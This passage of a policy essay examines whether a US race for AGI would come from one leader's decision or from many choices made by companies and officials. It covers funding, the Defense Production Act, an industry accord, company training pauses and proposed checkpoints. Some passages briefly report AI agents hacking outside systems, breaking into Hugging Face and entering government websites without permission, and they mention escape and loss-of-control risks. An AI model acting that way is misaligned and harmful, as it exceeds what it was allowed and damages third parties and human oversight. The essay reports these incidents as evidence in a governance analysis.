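Xi could also have decided in secret, as Attlee's government did about the British bomb. But a race for AGI would require concentrating enormous computing power in a few places, which is difficult to hide. ChinaTalk suggested watching for a sudden concentration of resources together with a change of tone in public statements, and the tone has begun to change. The finding that China had scattered its chips dates from early 2025, so it is weak evidence against a decision made since then.

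## Would a state's move to race for AGI be one choice or many?

ChinaTalk objected that asking whether "China" is racing assumes a single actor, and the objection applies at least as well to the United States. The American companies closest to AGI belong to their shareholders, and the federal government pays for very little of their work. A president can't order a race the way Stalin ordered a bomb in August 1945, because the companies are already doing much of what he would order.

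A state that raced for AGI would have to make at least five choices: to pay for computing and electricity, to merge or direct the laboratories, to make their research secret, to lift safety or legal limits, and to reject any mutual slowdown. A leader could make all five in an afternoon, but they could also come years apart, and some could happen without any leader choosing them.

### Which steps need a signature?

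| Step | How it can happen without a leader | What needs a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for computing and power | company budgets, loans, contracts with utilities | large federal spending, which Congress must also approve |
| Merging or directing laboratories | takeovers, joint ventures, ordinary defence contracts | compulsory orders; a full takeover probably needs an act of Congress |
| Secrecy | companies stop publishing and tighten security | a law to classify research that the government neither pays for nor controls |
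| Lifting limits | companies relax or ignore their own rules | repeal of a law or an executive order |
| Refusing a mutual slowdown | nobody makes an offer or answers one | rejection of a formal offer, if one arrives |

AI differs most from the bomb in how it is funded. Officials in the nuclear programmes could put off a clear decision only until someone had to pay for factories, but American AI companies raise their own money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced plans to spend about $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips. That is roughly eighteen times the cost of the entire wartime atomic project, which was about $35 billion in today's money. Not all of this is spending on AGI, since much of it serves customers who already rent computing power or use chatbots. But the same data centres can train larger models later, and nobody has to decide their ultimate purpose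 before paying for them.

Public officials have more say over electricity, though often not federal officials. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*, a newsletter post, that candidates for governor who wanted tougher rules for data centres had won in the November 2026 midterm elections in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

Directing the laboratories is harder to do without a signed order. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows a president to put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because the company would not lift its limits on military uses. The administration instead told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. It is unclear how far the Act would reach, because moving a chip order up the queue is much easier than making unwilling researchers train a model. Taking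 over a company would be harder still. When Truman seized the country's steel mills by executive order in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress.

Companies have kept their research secret for years without any official telling them to. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety. The US government can classify work it pays for or controls. To classify what private researchers discover with private money, it would probably need a law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it.

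A president can lift some limits alone. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked a Biden order that had required companies training the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Other limits fail inside companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, that limit failed without any government decision.

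Refusing a mutual slowdown differs from the other four choices because a government can do it by doing nothing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, have drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training and the most dangerous research. Much of the plan concerns verification, because neither side trusts the other. For the United States to join, the president would have to sign, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to consent if the agreement were a treaty, but staying out requires nobody's consent. As far as the public record shows, neither Trump nor Xi has offered the other a slowdown, so neither has had to refuse one.

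### Leadership in what?

American officials have talked about a race almost constantly since January 2025, but they have rarely said that the goal is AGI. After revoking Biden's AI order, Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion of private money on data centres over four years. He offered to help them get electricity. Three days after the revocation, he signed an order that made it national policy to sustain America's "global AI dominance".

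On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. It contained more than ninety measures, including faster permits for data centres, wider use of AI in government and exports of American AI to allies. *Winning the Race* said that whoever had the largest "AI ecosystem" would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That describes a race for market share and influence more than one to build a particular machine. In the same month the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together they could be worth $800 million, about 0.12% of the $650 billion.

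In his November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, Trump came closer to the language of a crash programme, comparing the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He directed the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research, to speed up discoveries in fields such as energy and materials. Officials could carry out the whole order without trying to build AGI.

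Two weeks later Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Supporters of the sales hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That policy is reasonable if a government wants dominance, but strange if it wants to reach AGI first. China then limited the imports, so neither government was acting as if the first to reach AGI would win everything.

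On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". On the same day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu, the companies agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and the text refers only vaguely to future laws.

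Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is meant to coordinate the federal effort so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes him. After the renaming, this may mean only that America should keep leading in AI. The Chinese term for AGI is similarly ambiguous. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have. One member chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, and his view would matter a lot if laboratories wanted to merge or agree on a pause. So far the task force looks like a committee that could run a race for AGI if someone ordered one.

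The order of 23 January 2025 is a fair date for the United States' decision to lead in AI, although Biden's officials had wanted to lead too. There is no such date for AGI. The government has contributed some of its powers, a lot of encouragement and relatively little money, but it describes its aim as dominance in AI generally. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, wrote in the company's 2018 charter that they would try to build AGI themselves. To decide to race for AGI, the government would have to adopt that company's aim as its own, and it has not done so in any public act.

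### The case for one big decision

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, put AGI at the top of its annual recommendations. It wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project's orders the highest priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill them before all others.

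Unlike the later federal programmes, the recommendation names AGI as the aim, treats China as the rival, and would commit public money and legal powers. If Congress had passed it and a president had signed it, historians could name the day the American race began. There is no public sign that Congress has passed it. The commission can only advise, so its report is evidence of what some influential people wanted.

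A stronger argument for expecting one decision is that companies can't do some of the work alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that the US government would therefore have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. But he thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with its big contractors, with the laboratories joining more or less voluntarily, rather than a simple order from the president.

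Leaders play a larger part in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. China's leader brings the country's AI researchers together in a single project. In one of the two endings, the United States slows down, and an American president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the trailing companies' AGI projects and move most of their computing power to the leading company. This lets the leading company be careful without falling behind China. A merger of laboratories can therefore serve either a race or a slowdown, and even an order this clear would not by itself show which one a president had chosen.

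That president also has less to decide in the scenario than it first seems. By the time an oversight committee votes on whether to keep using a suspect system, the fictional company has handed most of its research over to AI. The committee still has a real choice, but other people have already narrowed it, as they had narrowed Truman's in January 1950.

The table's right-hand column is the best evidence for the single-decision view. A government can't classify private research or take over a company unless someone authorizes it. If a race requires those steps, the change could be as sharp as Stalin's. It's less certain that a race does require them, since American companies have got this far without either and may reach AGI that way too.

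### Companies first, officials afterwards

In the rival account, companies build AI systems first, officials adjust to them, and each country cites the other's progress as a reason to keep going.

Company leaders point to foreign governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and added that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. Both essays argue for slowing down or accepting limits. If even these leaders think stopping is out of the question, their less cautious competitors are unlikely to stop voluntarily.

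Officials point back to the companies. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. The companies also push one another. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence partly to set a good example on safety, and that this leads others to race too. Amodei partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he acknowledges that being ahead helps his company pull others towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field.

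Everyone in this circle can honestly say that the others were already moving, so a national race can start without anyone lying or choosing it. They may also be exaggerating, since a company that calls its product vital to national security is more likely to get permits and contracts.

A government could slide into a race through a series of small favours to AI companies. It might guarantee a company's loans, and later feel entitled to protect its investment by vetting the staff. Something like this nearly began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government could guarantee borrowing for data centres. She backed away within a day. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because if one company failed others would take its place. He was treating the laboratories as ordinary competitors rather than as parts of a national project.

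That episode also shows a limit to drift. When a small step involves public money, someone has to approve it and may refuse. Newspapers had reported OpenAI's request by the evening, whereas Carol Weiss's mental health officials could let decisions accumulate because each one cost little and nobody outside was watching.

Altman and Amodei have chosen to build very powerful AI and have explained why in public, so "drift" is also the wrong word for what their companies are doing. If the United States is drifting, it is because the government has let these choices add up to something like a national effort without adopting them as its own.

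### When the companies stopped

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is a test of both accounts. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and was slowing its development. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that on 18 August the company went further, pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as reasons the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which the company's models broke into Hugging Face.

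The slowdown did not last long. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September GPT-6 Astra was on the market and so popular that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. Altman had just told his staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival labs, though getting them to agree could be difficult.

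Later that month OpenAI paused training again, this time because its agents had entered government websites without permission. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the second pause in three months. The company also held back its next release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI later said the training pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. In late October it announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

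Anthropic then delayed a model without being prompted by an incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

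So companies can stop despite competition, which the strongest believers in drift might not expect, but competition does seem to keep the stops short. In a passage quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring against American competitors, so for a company deciding whether to wait until January, China was apparently a less pressing rival than OpenAI.

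A company's decision to stop also binds only that company. Altman's idea of a joint pause would have done more, but competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law. They might need the government's approval, and then an official would have to make a choice that officials have so far avoided.

The pauses also count against the view that Washington has already decided to race. If reaching AGI before China were national policy, a halt at one of the leading companies would have been a setback for the government. By List and Pettit's standard, a state with that aim should have looked for a way around it, perhaps by pressing OpenAI to continue. No public account describes anyone doing so. Nine days after OpenAI stopped training, Trump met with the industry's leaders and asked them to regulate themselves.

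An eleven-day halt is a fairly weak test, because a government in a hurry might well accept one, particularly if it was meant to stop models from escaping. A year-long pause at all the leading companies would reveal much more, because Trump would have to accept it or try to end it. If he tried to end it to stay ahead of China, the United States would have decided to race for AGI.

### Making somebody choose

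Governments can make such moments come sooner by setting formal checkpoints, which are rules that work stops at a stated point until someone with authority allows it to continue. Truman's advisers cut a checkpoint from the draft of his hydrogen bomb decision.

Most proposals for AI have put the checkpoint at release. In June 2026 Amodei wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's policy with a plan OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which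 the evaluator cannot block anything. It also notes that most of what such a system needs, including threshold definitions, does not exist yet.

A checkpoint at release comes too late to settle whether a country races for AGI, because a company could build AGI, use it for its own research and never sell it. Amodei's November proposal would move the checkpoint earlier. As Parekh summarises it, companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when training or internal use begins. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each model for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. If a model passed a threshold of capability without matching safeguards, the government could stop the training run, even if there were no imminent danger. Parekh thought this came close to requiring a licence to train.

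Suppose Congress passed a law that let an agency stop AI training runs, and the agency stopped one at a leading company. The company would appeal to the White House and show how close China was. The president could back the agency and accept the delay, or he could overrule it. If he overruled it and gave beating China as his reason, he would have made a decision to race for AGI, which is missing from the record so far. He could no longer say that the companies were going ahead anyway, because the run would have stopped until he decided.

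Much would depend on what happens when nobody acts. If a run may proceed unless the agency objects within thirty days, a busy or timid agency will let runs through, and the country can drift toward AGI as before. If each run needs an official's approval, somebody has to sign each time, but approvals can become a habit. An agency that had approved nine models, each slightly larger than the last, would find it hard to explain refusing the tenth. Its officials might never feel that they had approved AGI, only a model a little better than the last one. A threshold set in advance offers some protection because it establishes which of those small steps should be treated as a major one.

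Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as a start. This would slow a race without forcing anyone to choose whether to race. Suppose the next model needs 180 days of work at the researchers' present pace, and a newly trained model doubles that pace. If they use the new model immediately, the work takes 90 days. If they wait 14 days, they do 14 days' work at the old pace and the other 166 at double speed, for 97 days in all. A 60-day wait would bring the total to 120 days, and a 90-day wait to 135.

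At the current pace, Anthropic's wait would delay its work by about a week. This assumes that AI doubles the speed of the work, which is plausible because the nonprofit METR found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If a later model made researchers ten times as fast, the work would take 18 days without a wait and about 31 days with a 14-day wait. Even a short wait matters more as AI gets better at improving itself, which supports Amodei's case for starting with one. But the wait isn't a checkpoint, because the work speeds up on the fifteenth day without anyone having approved it.

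OpenAI's leaders would also limit how capable superintelligence becomes, and raise the limit only as safeguards prove effective. Parekh pointed out that they don't say who would enforce it. OpenAI had promised the month before, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, to publish proposals that combine joint action by the laboratories with government intervention, so it may yet name an enforcer. If the companies enforce the limit on themselves, the choice will stay with them, as it does now.

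An American state might set up a checkpoint before the federal government does. Amodei offers his principles to the states as well, and wants any federal law to leave them free to go further in most areas. California and New York already have laws on frontier AI, which he would like them to strengthen. If California gave its officials power to stop a training run, a governor could halt work that a president wanted to continue. The federal government would then have to overrule the state or accept the delay, and could no longer leave the pace of AI to the companies.

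Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill for January 2027, when their party takes control of both houses. Any bill needs Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. A veto would be a real choice, but it would not by itself show that America had decided to race, though his opponents would probably say it did. He might veto the bill because he dislikes regulation, and the companies would go on as before, at a pace that no official had chosen.
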